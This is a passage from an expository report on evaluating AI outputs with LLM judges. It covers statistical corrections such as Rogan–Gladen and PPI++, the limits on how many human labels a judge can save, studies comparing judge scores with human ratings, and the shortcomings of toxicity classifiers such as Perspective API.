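| Rogan–Gladen | 1.25 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 124 |

(In sample B the estimated specificity is only 0.85, so the Rogan–Gladen weight rises to 1.33.)

In both samples the judge flags about 4 points more than it does elsewhere, and the evaluator cannot tell whether the cause is extra toxicity or extra false alarms. Rogan–Gladen counts the whole excess as toxicity, which is correct for sample A and badly wrong for B. Using the human labels alone works better for B than for A. PPI++ is a compromise between these methods and is not exactly right for either sample, but it has the smallest error on average.

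Chen and colleagues prove that, with randomly drawn labels and large samples, PPI++ at its best weight is at least as precise as plain PPI for pass/fail outputs, and plain PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. The variance is a parabola in the weight λ, and the best weight is at its lowest point. For a judge that is better than chance, the best weight is never above 1, because one flag cannot count for more than one toxic reply. Plain PPI uses a weight of exactly 1. Rogan–Gladen uses 1/J, which is above 1 unless the judge is perfect, so it is further from the best weight and has a higher variance. The difference is much larger for a weak judge, because 1/J grows as J shrinks.

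In simulations by Chen and colleagues, PPI++ typically gave intervals 35 to 55 percent narrower than those of plain PPI. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. Chen and colleagues also show that no method of this kind can beat PPI++ for pass/fail outputs. For graded scores, an evaluator may do better by replacing the straight line behind λ with a curve, such as one fitted by isotonic calibration, which assumes only that the average human score never falls as the judge's score rises.

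Their test on real data is less encouraging than the theory. They took human votes on Claude Opus 4 against three other models, used 10 percent of the votes as labels, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the rest. The 90 percent intervals for the win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with plain PPI, and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen, which is almost uninformative. The comparison doesn't include an estimate from the human labels alone. For the 41 to 49 labels available, the textbook formula gives a width of about 0.23 to 0.26, so the judges, whose discrimination was only 0.14 to 0.46, seem to have contributed little or nothing.

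### When the labels come from another population

Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen, though they acknowledge that other methods can have lower variance. Their argument concerns evaluators who want to reuse earlier labels while the share of correct or toxic outputs changes from one batch of test data to the next. Rogan–Gladen remains valid as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, because it uses only those two quantities from the labelled sample. PPI and PPI++ also rely on the sample's average human label, or on the average gap between human and judge labels, and both of these change with the true rate.

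Suppose the evaluator keeps the old labels, from when 10 percent of replies were toxic and the judge flagged 18 percent. The table shows the estimates for two kinds of change.

| | Toxicity rises to 30%, judge's error rates unchanged | Toxicity stays at 10%, judge's sensitivity falls to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 30 | 10 |
| Judge's raw rate | 34 | 14 |
| Old human labels alone | 10 | 10 |
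| PPI++ | 17.7 | 8.1 |
| PPI | 26 | 6 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 30 | 5 |

In the first case the ranking by precision reverses. A small λ keeps the estimate close to the outdated human average, whereas 1/J is exactly the weight that converts a change in flags into a change in toxicity. In the second case Rogan–Gladen does worst, because it enlarges a false change by dividing it by 0.8. The second case could easily arise if an agent's open insults gave way to veiled ones.

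Lee and colleagues confirm the first case in a simulation where the labelled and test sets have different true rates. The simulation keeps the judge's error rates fixed, so it illustrates the algebra but does not show whether real judges' error rates stay fixed. Chen and colleagues assume that the labels are a random sample from the same population, and leave shift to future work. The mathematics in the two papers is consistent, but their advice applies to different situations. An evaluator with fresh labels should use PPI++, while one with old labels needs a reason to believe that the judge's error rates have not changed. In the lay summary of the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues describe the calibration-based approach as "often, though not always" more reliable for the same number of labels.

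Fiedler tested the assumption on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The judge had a discrimination of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Rogan–Gladen with one set of labels for both models made the error worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true 4.8. Fiedler advises evaluators to report the judge's discrimination on each system, and the difference between them, before sharing labels. That check requires labels from every system, which reduces the number of labels saved by sharing.

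Lee and colleagues concede that the length or style of a response may influence the judge. They suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, then correcting each group with its own rates. This works if length explains the change in the judge's errors, but the evaluator has to know which feature to split on.

All of these methods also treat the human labels as correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the labels contain errors, the estimated sensitivity and false-positive rate measure the judge's agreement with the annotator, not its accuracy. Suppose people catch 90 percent of toxic replies and wrongly mark 5 percent of harmless ones, independently of the judge's errors. They then mark 13.5 percent of replies as toxic, and as the evaluator collects more labels, both corrections converge on that figure instead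 of the true 10 percent. The judge's sensitivity appears to be 63 percent when it is actually 90 percent. The paper shows how to correct for this when the human error rates are known and the two sets of errors are independent for replies with the same true label.

### How many labels a judge can save

Even an unlimited number of judge verdicts reduces the need for human labels only so far. Let R² be the squared correlation between judge and human scores, which is the share of the variation in human scores that a straight line through the judge's scores explains. At the best weight, PPI++ then has 1 − R² times the variance of human labels alone, so it cuts the standard error by

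1 − √(1 − R²)

The correction cuts the standard error by 5 percent at an R² of 0.1, 29 percent at 0.5 and 68 percent at 0.9. The saving in labels is larger, because the standard error falls only with the square root of their number. To match the precision of 1,000 human labels used alone, an evaluator would need 900, 500 or 100 labels respectively. The 2018 paper on debiasing had already noted that halving the number of labels requires a correlation of at least 0.707.

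Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased estimator for pass/fail outputs can avoid this limit, provided that the labels are a random sample from the population being measured and the estimator uses only the scores, not the text of the prompts. The theorem does not cover Rogan–Gladen with old labels, which assumes fixed error rates instead of random sampling.

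With a finite number of outputs the saving is smaller. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives the factor by which a judge multiplies the value of the labels as

1 / (1 − R² × (1 − labelled outputs / all outputs))

and recommends an R² of at least 0.4, which multiplied the effective sample by about 1.5 in its setting. In the toxicity example R² is 0.39 and only 2 percent of the replies have labels, so the factor is 1.62 and 200 labels are worth 324. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) turns the calculation around to plan a study. With an R² of 0.7 and 2,000 judge ratings, 65 human reviews are enough, and by the formula above they are worth about 200. Adding more judge ratings helps less and less.

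How often a judge agrees with people is a poor guide to these savings. Suppose 10 percent of replies are toxic and a judge flags 10 percent at random. It agrees with people on 82 percent of replies, and its judge–truth gap is zero. Its R² is also zero, so it saves no labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a case exists for every agreement rate of at least 50 percent and below 100 percent.

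### The "twice the data" theorem

The maximum R² depends on how accurate the judge is compared with the system it evaluates. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge agrees with the truth on at least half of the outputs, but no more often than the system produces a good output, then R² is at most 0.5. The judge can therefore at best halve the number of labels needed. This limit matters most for new models, which are often better at a task than any available judge.

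The toxicity example shows why. Of 1,000 replies, 100 are toxic, and suppose the judge is wrong about 100 replies. If all its errors are misses, it flags nothing and is useless. At best, all its errors are false alarms, so it catches every toxic reply but flags 200 replies in total, and only half of the flags are correct. R² is then 0.44, and it approaches 0.5 as toxic replies become rarer, provided errors stay as common as toxic replies. The judge in the running example has 10 misses and 90 false alarms per 1,000 replies, so its R² is slightly lower, at 0.39.

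For toxicity, a judge is "no more accurate than the system" if it makes errors at least as often as the agent produces toxic replies. Even a very accurate judge can meet this condition when toxicity is rare. If 2 percent of replies are toxic, a judge that is right 98 percent of the time cannot reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

The theorem covers pass/fail scores and any unbiased estimator. For judges that give probabilities, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit only for PPI++ with recalibrated scores. In their experiments with pass/fail scores, the saving in labels stayed below twofold except where leading models judged a much weaker one.

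The saving in labels can exceed a factor of 2 if judging is much easier than the task itself, or if developers have enough data to train a specialised judge. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many errors as the system, the maximum factor rises from 2 to 2/ε. For example, if 5 percent of replies are toxic and the judge is wrong on 1 percent of all replies, ε is 0.2 and the theoretical maximum is a tenfold saving. The actual saving is just under sixfold, even if all the errors are false alarms. Sampling separately from different groups of outputs may also help, but when Dorner and colleagues tried this on models near the frontier, the judge still rarely more than doubled the value of the labels.

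## Comparisons with human ratings: quality scores

The formulas for correcting a judge's scores assume that its error rates are known. Experiments can measure how large real judges' errors are by having people and judges score the same outputs. In the studies below, people rated the quality of workplace documents, essays, program code, conversations and advice to students.

### Judges that rank alike and score differently

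In their audit, Lyu and Thompson used the workers' ratings of AI responses from a US survey with 45,796 ratings. They compared the judges with the workers on 4,501 of these ratings, which came from tasks and raters that do not appear in the rest.

Of the 33 judge set-ups, 29 gave lower scores than the workers on average, and the median set-up was 1.18 points too low on the nine-point scale. Claude Opus 4.7 was the harshest, at 3.23 points too low, and had the lowest acceptance share, 3.0 percent. Llama 3.3 70B gave almost every response an 8 and had the highest acceptance share, 97.9 percent.

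How well a judge ranks responses is a poor guide to whether its scores are too high or too low overall. Opus ranked 59.5 percent of response pairs in the same order as the workers (counting a tie as half), and a small Qwen model trained on 36,649 of the workers' ratings did so for 59.6 percent, but their average scores were 4.4 points apart. Despite its training, the Qwen model scored responses too high. It gave an 8 or a 9 to 90 percent of them, whereas workers had given those scores to half of the training examples. It may have learned to give the most common ratings.

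The best judge ordered 65.8 percent of pairs correctly, only slightly more than the 64.3 percent for a simple word-frequency regression trained on the same ratings.

Lyu and Thompson also tested ways to choose among these judges. They repeatedly split the tasks in half, picked a judge on one half and measured its error on the other. Picking the judge with the highest ranking accuracy gave an average error of 10.5 percentage points in the share of acceptable responses. Picking the judge whose acceptance share was closest to the workers' reduced the error to 5.8 points and lowered ranking accuracy by less than 2 points. Picking the judge with the smallest average bias did worst, with an error of 17.3 points, because it always selected a judge whose scores bunched near the threshold.

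Essay marking shows the same pattern. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on average, a difference that correlation alone would not have revealed, since all the judges' correlations with the human marks lay between 0.47 and 0.56. On a second set of essays, in English, the judges varied in severity 8 to 15 times as much as trained human raters did.

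A judge's severity can also change when its developer updates the model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average mark changed in every pair, by up to 133 points. A school that switched models between two years could mistake this for a change in its pupils' writing. Asking the same model several times and averaging the marks makes them more stable but does not remove the bias. Sunkavalli instead recommends re-marking a fixed set of essays at regular intervals. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would have required about 100.

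### Stretched and squeezed differences

A judge's scores can also misrepresent the size of an improvement. In Asjad's comparison of raw and tidied program code, the judge's scores ranked the code similarly to the human rater's (ρ = 0.77) but showed an improvement 2.8 times as large.

| Quality | Human, raw → tidied | Judge, raw → tidied | Judge's gap ÷ human's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of comments | 1.45 → 4.90 | 1.00 → 4.85 | 1.1 |
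| Clarity of names | 2.05 → 4.60 | 1.10 → 4.65 | 1.4 |
| Clarity of structure | 3.65 → 4.25 | 3.15 → 4.50 | 2.3 |
| Overall usefulness | 3.00 → 4.25 | 1.30 → 4.75 | 2.8 |

The judge and the human nearly agreed about the comments and differed most on the overall rating. The judge's overall rating for raw code (1.30) is close to its ratings for names and comments, while the human's (3.00) is closer to the rating for structure. Perhaps the judge considered code without helpful names useless, while the human thought someone could still work with it.

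The evidence is also noisy. When Asjad's one volunteer rated four of the pairs a second time, the new ratings differed from the old ones by 0.94 points on average, which is not much less than the average difference of 1.20 between human and judge. Asjad therefore relies only on the systematic pattern that the judge gave a larger gap than the human did in 17 of the 20 pairs. The correlation of 0.77 pools raw and tidied code, so any scorer that prefers tidied code will get a fairly high value. For structure, where the human saw little improvement, the correlation was only 0.37.

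Language models that judged programming feedback had the opposite fault. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged all the feedback as valid or invalid, and people labelled the feedback from six of the models. About 7.5 percent of the labelled feedback was invalid, for example because it described an error that the program did not contain. Most models recognised more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback.

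Take a judge with rates of exactly 96 and 25 percent. If 92.5 percent of a model's feedback is valid, the judge accepts

0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.75 = 94.4 percent

which looks like a small error. If another model's feedback is 86.5 percent valid, the judge accepts 93.2 percent. A real difference of 6 points has shrunk to 1.2, because the judge multiplies every difference by its discrimination, here 0.96 − 0.75 = 0.21. Its overall accuracy, 91 percent, hides the problem. A judge that called everything valid would be right 92.5 percent of the time.

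### What recalibration repairs

An evaluator with some human ratings can try to correct the scale. Lyu and Thompson used isotonic calibration, which replaces each judge score with an estimate of the average worker rating for responses that receive it. They fitted it on four fifths of the tasks and tested it on the remaining fifth, in rotation. The average bias fell to 0.003 points or less for each of the 32 judges that scored nearly all the responses.

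Lyu and Thompson did just as well without a judge by giving every response in the test fifth the average worker rating from the other four fifths, which put the average off by only 0.001. Calibration makes the average of the adjusted scores equal the average of the human ratings used for fitting, so on new tasks of the same kind the average will be about right even if the judge's scores are random. A small average bias after calibration is therefore no evidence that the judge's scores added any information.

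The judges' scores gave very little information about which responses were better than others. After calibration, the best judge explained 8.5 percent of the variance in individual ratings (R² = 0.085). The workers' ratings had a standard deviation of 1.94 points, which fell only to 1.85 after accounting for that judge's score.

This also explains why calibrated scores still gave the wrong share of acceptable responses. With an R² of 0.085, they have a standard deviation of only about 0.57 points and cluster around the workers' average of 6.97. Roughly half therefore fall on each side of the threshold of 7, although workers accepted 61.1 percent of responses. The median error across judges was 10.7 percentage points. Lyu and Thompson reduced the error to 0.1 percentage points or less by instead calibrating the probability that a worker would rate the response 7 or higher and averaging these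 probabilities, though the constant again did equally well.

Judge scores also did little to reduce the number of human ratings needed. By the variance bound, an R² of 0.085 can reduce the standard error by at most 4.3 percent, so 100 human ratings combined with judge scores can be at most about as precise as 109 human ratings alone. In simulations that hid some of the ratings, adding calibrated judge scores to the remaining human ratings typically did not make estimates more precise. The confidence intervals were slightly wider, partly because fitting the calibration adds uncertainty.

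Each response had only one rating, so some of the unexplained variance comes from disagreement among workers, and the judges may track the average worker's opinion more closely than the 8.5 percent figure indicates. This doesn't change the saving in labels, because an evaluator who pays for single ratings gets the same noise.

Judge scores are more useful where judges and people agree more. The correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 in the essay study correspond to an R² of 0.22 to 0.31. With unlimited judge scores, each human mark would then be worth up to 1.3 to 1.5 human marks used alone. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 essays with human marks were enough to remove most of the error that calibration can remove. Calibration reduced the apparent fall between model versions from 133 points to 0.1. The remaining error came from each judge's disagreement with people about particular essays.

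### Matching the mean and standard deviation

New LLM judges appear constantly, and researchers who use different ones cannot compare their results. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) propose that everyone calibrate their judges on the same anchor set, a small, fixed set of items with human scores. Their anchor set comes from CANDOR, a corpus of recorded conversations between strangers who answered a survey afterwards about how the conversation went. The researchers used the answers to give each of 1,636 conversations a success score from 0 to 1. Four models rated the same conversations from 0 to 10, some from the audio and some from transcripts, and the highest rank correlation with the human scores was 0.32.

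To select the anchor set, Züfle and colleagues drew 1,000 candidate subsets at random. For each subset, they fitted a calibration and measured the Wasserstein distance between calibrated judge scores and human scores, which is the average amount scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. They kept the subset with the lowest average distance across judges. When testing the method on a judge, they left that judge out of the search. Compared with using a random subset, this selection reduced the distance from 0.64 to 0.49 with 8 conversations and from 0.51 to 0.48 with 32, but did not help with 128. Without calibration, the distance was about 0.7. They settled on 32 conversations as a compromise between noise and the cost of labelling.

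A new judge rates these 32 conversations, and a formula then puts its scores on the human scale:

calibrated score = human mean + (human SD / judge SD) × (judge score − judge mean)

SD is the standard deviation, and all four statistics come from the anchor set, where the human mean is 0.785 and the human SD is 0.094. Suppose a strict judge gives the anchor conversations an average of 6.2, with an SD of 1.5. If it gives a new conversation an 8, the calibrated score is 0.785 + (0.094 / 1.5) × 1.8 = 0.90, which is excellent. An 8 from a lenient judge that averages 8.0 becomes 0.785, the human mean.

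Choosing the straight line that directly minimises the Wasserstein distance did better with 32 conversations (0.41). Züfle and colleagues still recommend matching the mean and SD, which needs only the formula.

Both methods are meant to produce the right distribution of scores, but a judge can produce that distribution and still be wrong about individual conversations. In the invented example below, people and two judges rate four conversations.

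| Conversation | People | Judge X | X calibrated | Judge Y | Y calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.6 | 8.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 5 | 0.7 | 7.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 6 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 7 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 0.9 |

After calibration, both judges' scores have the same mean, SD and set of values as the human scores, so the Wasserstein distance is zero for each. Judge X's scores match the human scores on every conversation, while Judge Y's match on only one. Judge Y's rank correlation with the human scores is 0.4, higher than any judge's in the study.

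For single items, a matched score can be worse than no judge at all. If judge and human scores have the same mean and SD and a correlation of r, the typical (root-mean-square) difference between them is

SD × √(2(1 − r))

With an SD of 0.094 and an r of 0.32, the typical error is 0.11. An evaluator who gave every conversation the human average of 0.785 would have a typical error of 0.094, and the judge does better than that only if r is above 0.5. The formula also exaggerates extremes. If the relation is linear, conversations with a matched score of 0.90 would have an average human score of about 0.785 + 0.32 × 0.115 = 0.82.

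Züfle and colleagues also applied the calibration to 200 phone calls in which people booked or changed a flight with an AI system or a human agent. It put the judges' scores on a common scale, reducing the average distance between their overall scores from 1.44 to 0.29. It did not make the judges better at telling good calls from bad ones, because rescaling scores doesn't change their order. The best judge agreed with people 64.7 percent of the time about which of two calls had handled the task better. Always choosing the shorter call matched people's choices 65.0 percent of the time, and the human raters agreed with one another 84.2 percent of the time.

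### Modelling the judge's errors

Mean and SD matching applies one correction to all outputs. If a judge is too harsh on long answers and too kind to short ones, the correction has to depend on length. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, describe a statistical model, called Bridge, that does this. It assumes that people's ratings of an output reflect an underlying score, and that the judge's underlying score is

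judge = β × human + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

where the x's are measurable features of the output, such as its length. If a γ is negative, the judge gives outputs with more of that feature a lower score than people's opinion of them would justify.

Neither underlying score can be observed directly. To fit the model, Maia Polo and colleagues first obtain the judge's probability for each possible rating, either from the judge's internal probabilities or by asking it 50 times. They convert these probabilities into an underlying score, which for a pass/fail rating is the log-odds of a pass. They then use ordinal logistic regression on a small set of human ratings to estimate β, the γ's and the cut-offs between adjacent human ratings.

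They applied this to six judges and two sets of human ratings. In BigGen Bench, annotators rated responses from 1 to 5, and in Chatbot Arena, users chose between two responses. Even without features, the model fitted on 20 to 320 human ratings predicted human ratings better than the judges' raw ratings did.

When Maia Polo and colleagues added features, they found that all six judges undervalued length on both sets, compared with people. On Chatbot Arena, the judges also undervalued creative and engaging responses and overvalued bold text. The length result is surprising because earlier research found that judges favour long answers. Maia Polo and colleagues attribute the difference to comparing individual responses, whereas the earlier work compared whole systems.

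The effects are large enough to matter. GPT-4.1's coefficient for length on Chatbot Arena was −0.54 per standard deviation. Suppose GPT-4.1 gives response B a 60 percent chance of being better than response A (log-odds of 0.41), and B is one standard deviation longer. With β set to 1 and ties ignored, the corrected log-odds are 0.41 + 0.54 = 0.95, so people would prefer B about 72 percent of the time.

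These coefficients are associations in observational data. Longer answers may also be more thorough, so users who seem to prefer length may in fact prefer thoroughness. The model also corrects only for the features included in it.

Jain and colleagues took a simpler approach and modelled only each judge's two error rates, but they tried voting first. In the worst case, a single judge's estimate of the share of valid feedback was off by 17.6 percentage points. A majority vote of all 14 judges reduced the worst error only to 14.8 points, mainly because about 10 percent of the verdicts were missing or malformed. Repairing the data reduced it to 4.8 points. A rule that rejected feedback when at least four judges objected did best, with a worst error of 2.8 points. Voting could not improve the estimate much more because none of the 14 judges had objected to about a quarter of the invalid feedback.

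Their regression applies the equation behind the Rogan–Gladen correction to every pairing of model and judge. With 14 models and 14 judges, this gives 196 equations and 42 unknowns: the true share of valid feedback for each model and two error rates for each judge. Without any human labels, the regression was off by 15.8 points, because a judge that approves nearly everything produces much the same results as a judge rating excellent feedback. With human labels for one model, it matched the best vote, and with labels for five, it was off by 1.2 points.

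The comparison somewhat favours the regression, because the 1.2 is an average error over six tests, each on the one labelled model left out of the fitting, whereas the 2.8 is the largest of six errors. The six true shares were 86.5, 92.8, 92.8, 93.1, 93.5 and 95.4 percent. Guessing each one from the average of the other five gives a mean error of 2.3 points, so using the judges' verdicts roughly halved the error. The method also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it judges, and Fiedler's biology experiment shows that this assumption can be badly wrong.

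### When the score selects the outputs

The people in these studies rated ordinary responses, essays and conversations, which nobody had selected for their high scores from a judge. Comparing the judge's scores with human ratings on such a sample shows how far its average is off, how much it exaggerates or understates differences, and which features bias its scores. The same judge can have a much larger error once someone uses its scores to select outputs.

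The matched conversation judge with a correlation of 0.32 has an average gap of zero from people. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the 5 percent of conversations that it scores highest have an average calibrated score of 0.98, but people would give them only about 0.85. Selecting conversations by the judge's score therefore raises the average gap from 0 to 0.13, even though the judge and the conversations are unchanged.

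An evaluator could predict that gap from the agreement study if the study reports the right correlation. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that the usual correlation, calculated across all responses, can mislead. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts, and its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, some of which led to better responses from every model. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Choosing the response that GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21 percent of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random choice, partly because GPT-5 gave identical scores to two thirds of the pairs of responses.

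Landesberg's test selects from existing responses, but training can produce responses unlike any in the sample. If a developer trains a chat agent using scores from a judge that overrates bold text, the agent may use far more of it than any response in Chatbot Arena. A coefficient estimated on ordinary responses may not hold for the agent's responses.

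## Comparisons with human ratings: toxicity scores

Many toxicity scores estimate how likely a reader is to call a text toxic, not how bad the text is, so they differ from essay scores, which estimate quality. Toxic outputs are also usually rare, so most of the texts a judge flags can be false alarms even when its false-positive rate is low.

### Likelihood and severity

Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, has been the standard tool for almost a decade. It gives short texts a score between 0 and 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that would probably drive someone out of a discussion. The score estimates how likely a reader is to see a text that way. A score of 0.7 therefore indicates a higher estimated likelihood than 0.5, but *Challenges in Detoxifying Language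 Models* (Welbl, Glaese et al., 2021) points out that the text's toxicity is not necessarily more severe.

Suppose 20 of every 100 replies from chat agent A are mildly rude, and 10 of every 100 from chat agent B are threats. The classifier scores each of these replies 0.9 and all others 0. On a severity scale from 0 to 1, people rate a mildly rude reply 0.2 and a threat 1.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
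|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies per 100 | 20 rude remarks | 10 threats |
| Average likelihood score | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Average severity | 0.04 | 0.10 |

An evaluator who treats the average score as a measure of severity would conclude that A is twice as toxic as B, even though B is two and a half times as severe. Mild cases easily dominate such an average because they are more common. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), people rated 39 percent of comments slightly or moderately toxic and only 8 percent very or extremely toxic.

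Expected maximum toxicity, a widely used metric, is easy to misread in the same way. Researchers generate 25 continuations of each prompt, take the highest score and average these maximums over all prompts. The highest score goes to the continuation that the classifier rates most likely to be toxic, which may not be the most severe. A string of swear words can easily score higher than a calmly worded threat. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless describes the resulting average as the worst-case scenario.

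Joh, Li and Hemsley (2025), in *How Growing Toxicity Manifests*, rejected Perspective for this reason when they studied 4.65 million posts about US immigration, and asked language models to rate toxicity from 1 to 5 instead. On English texts with human ratings, GPT-4.1-nano's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.77, and those of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, at 0.72. They chose Gemma, which rated the posts for about $20. The texts in this check were not posts about immigration, for which the correlation may be different.

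Researchers also disagree about whether Perspective's score is a usable probability. Welbl and colleagues describe it as calibrated. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a data set that was half toxic and half harmless, which is far from the mix in real text. If a score is correct for such a data set, an evaluator can convert it to another true rate by multiplying odds:

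odds that the text is toxic = score / (1 − score) × true rate / (1 − true rate)

A score of 0.9 means a 50 percent chance of toxicity where 10 percent of texts are toxic, and an 8 percent chance where 1 percent are. These figures assume that toxic and harmless texts each resemble those in Jigsaw's data set, which is doubtful for replies from a chat agent.

### Perspective as a research standard

In a position paper published in April 2026, Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Eighteen critiqued the tool, and 83 tested it as one toxicity detector among others. The remaining 140 relied on its scores for their own results: 61 evaluated language models, 50 studied online discussions and 29 filtered training data.

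Many of these papers made claims that the tool could not support. Some researchers used the toxicity score to measure hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models without mentioning that these differ from toxicity. The difference can be large. On tweets by members of the US Congress, Perspective's F1 score against human labels for incivility was at most 0.33 at any threshold. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of uncivil tweets found, and its maximum is 1. Perspective also processed only the first 501 characters of a text, so an insult at the end of a long reply did not affect the score.

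Comparisons between languages are similarly unreliable. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) found that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

Jigsaw also sometimes retrained the model without telling users. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 text openings that researchers use to provoke toxic continuations. The number scored as toxic fell from 21,744 in the published data to 11,676. They then rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark. On its main toxicity metric, 13 models got a different value and 24 changed rank, including an OpenAI model that rose from 35th to 23rd. A developer who compared a new model's score with an older published one could have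 mistaken the effect of Jigsaw's update for an improvement in the model.

The most serious problem for an evaluator is circularity. Researchers used Perspective to label training data for other toxicity classifiers, to filter toxic documents out of language models' training data, and to grade the resulting systems. Suppose the tool wrongly flags texts that mention being gay. If a developer uses it to remove those texts, the trained model writes about the subject less often and gets a better score from the same tool. A second round of Perspective scores would repeat the mistake, which an anchor with independent errors could reveal. Hartmann and colleagues argue this from individual cases and have not measured the size of the effect. They also point out that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, and closed competitors may be no better.

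Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, and according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the company will not help users migrate. After that date, nobody will be able to score a new system with Perspective or check an old score. Researchers can still compare systems they scored at the same time. To compare a new system with an old baseline, they will need the baseline's original outputs so they can score both with another tool, and they cannot make a valid comparison if only the published average survives.

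Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets. Developers of a replacement can score the same texts to see how the two scales relate. The archive is a snapshot, so it can't restore the scale that Perspective used in 2020. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels for new evaluations where possible, and otherwise a calibrated classifier with public weights.

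### Lowering the score, then asking people

In 2021, Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind tested what happens to this score when a model is optimised to lower it. They tried to make a language model with 1.4 billion parameters less toxic in three ways. They removed training documents with high Perspective scores, keeping only 22 percent of the training documents in the strictest version. They generated up to four continuations and used a separate classifier to select one with a low toxicity score. They also steered the model's internal states away from toxic text during generation.

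With all three methods combined, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations received an automatic toxicity score above 0.5 fell from 44 to 1 percent for harmless prompts and from 87 to 8 percent for toxic prompts.

At least three people then rated the toxicity of each of 300 continuations for every version of the model. Their average ratings fell too, so the optimisation had worked, at least at first. The methods that lowered the automatic score most also tended to lower the human ratings most.

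People considered far fewer of the continuations that still scored above 0.75 toxic than the scores indicated, and the gap grew as the interventions became stronger. After the strongest interventions, most of these continuations were false positives. The scores therefore overstated the remaining toxicity, whereas they understate it in the example where veiled insults replace open ones. However, this analysis would miss most veiled insults because it covers only high scores, and veiled insults would mostly score low.

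Mentions of identity groups explain part of the divergence. Among continuations with a score above 0.5, the share containing the word "gay" rose from 4.1 percent in the original model to 30.2 percent after the strictest filtering of the training data. One of the researchers read 50 continuations as a rough check and considered 32 percent false positives, 34 percent toxic and the rest unclear. If developers had kept lowering the score, they might mainly have taught the model to avoid the subject. The filtered model had already become worse at predicting text about minority groups and text in African-American English.

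Automated scores and human ratings also differed when prompts varied by dialect. When Welbl and colleagues prompted the strictly filtered model with tweets, the chance of a continuation with a high automated toxicity score was 22 percent for African-American English and 14 percent for white-aligned English. Human raters did not confirm this gap, giving average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, respectively. With only 100 continuations per group, the standard errors were 0.03 and 0.04, so a small real difference in either direction is still possible.

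The correlation between scores and ratings fell from 0.49 for the original model to 0.30 after the strictest data filtering and 0.17 with selection among continuations added, but was 0.49 again with all three methods. The last version produced only three texts in the highest score band for people to rate. The finding about false positives is more convincing because it appeared across several methods and has a plausible cause.

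### Language-model judges against human labels

*RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of language models as toxicity judges outside English. Professional translators adapted 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts to each of 27 other languages, and native speakers contributed culturally specific prompts that contained no swear words. Human annotators labelled everything for eight kinds of harm, and ten models then did the same.

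The results depended heavily on the measure of agreement. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, gave exactly the same label as people more often than any of the other nine models, but came second to last on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A judge that marks every prompt as toxic has a κ of zero, even if it matches the human labels on 90 percent of them. Most prompts in RTP-LX are harmful, so high agreement with a low κ is likely.

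GPT-4 Turbo agreed most closely with human annotators, but its average kappa was about 0.22 below the 0.62 that annotators reached with one another. The models recognised violence, sexual content and insults, but all of them had difficulty with microaggressions and bias. Some also flagged many harmless continuations, up to 40 percent in the case of Gemma 2B, the worst model. Agreement was up to about 10 percent lower in languages with less text online.

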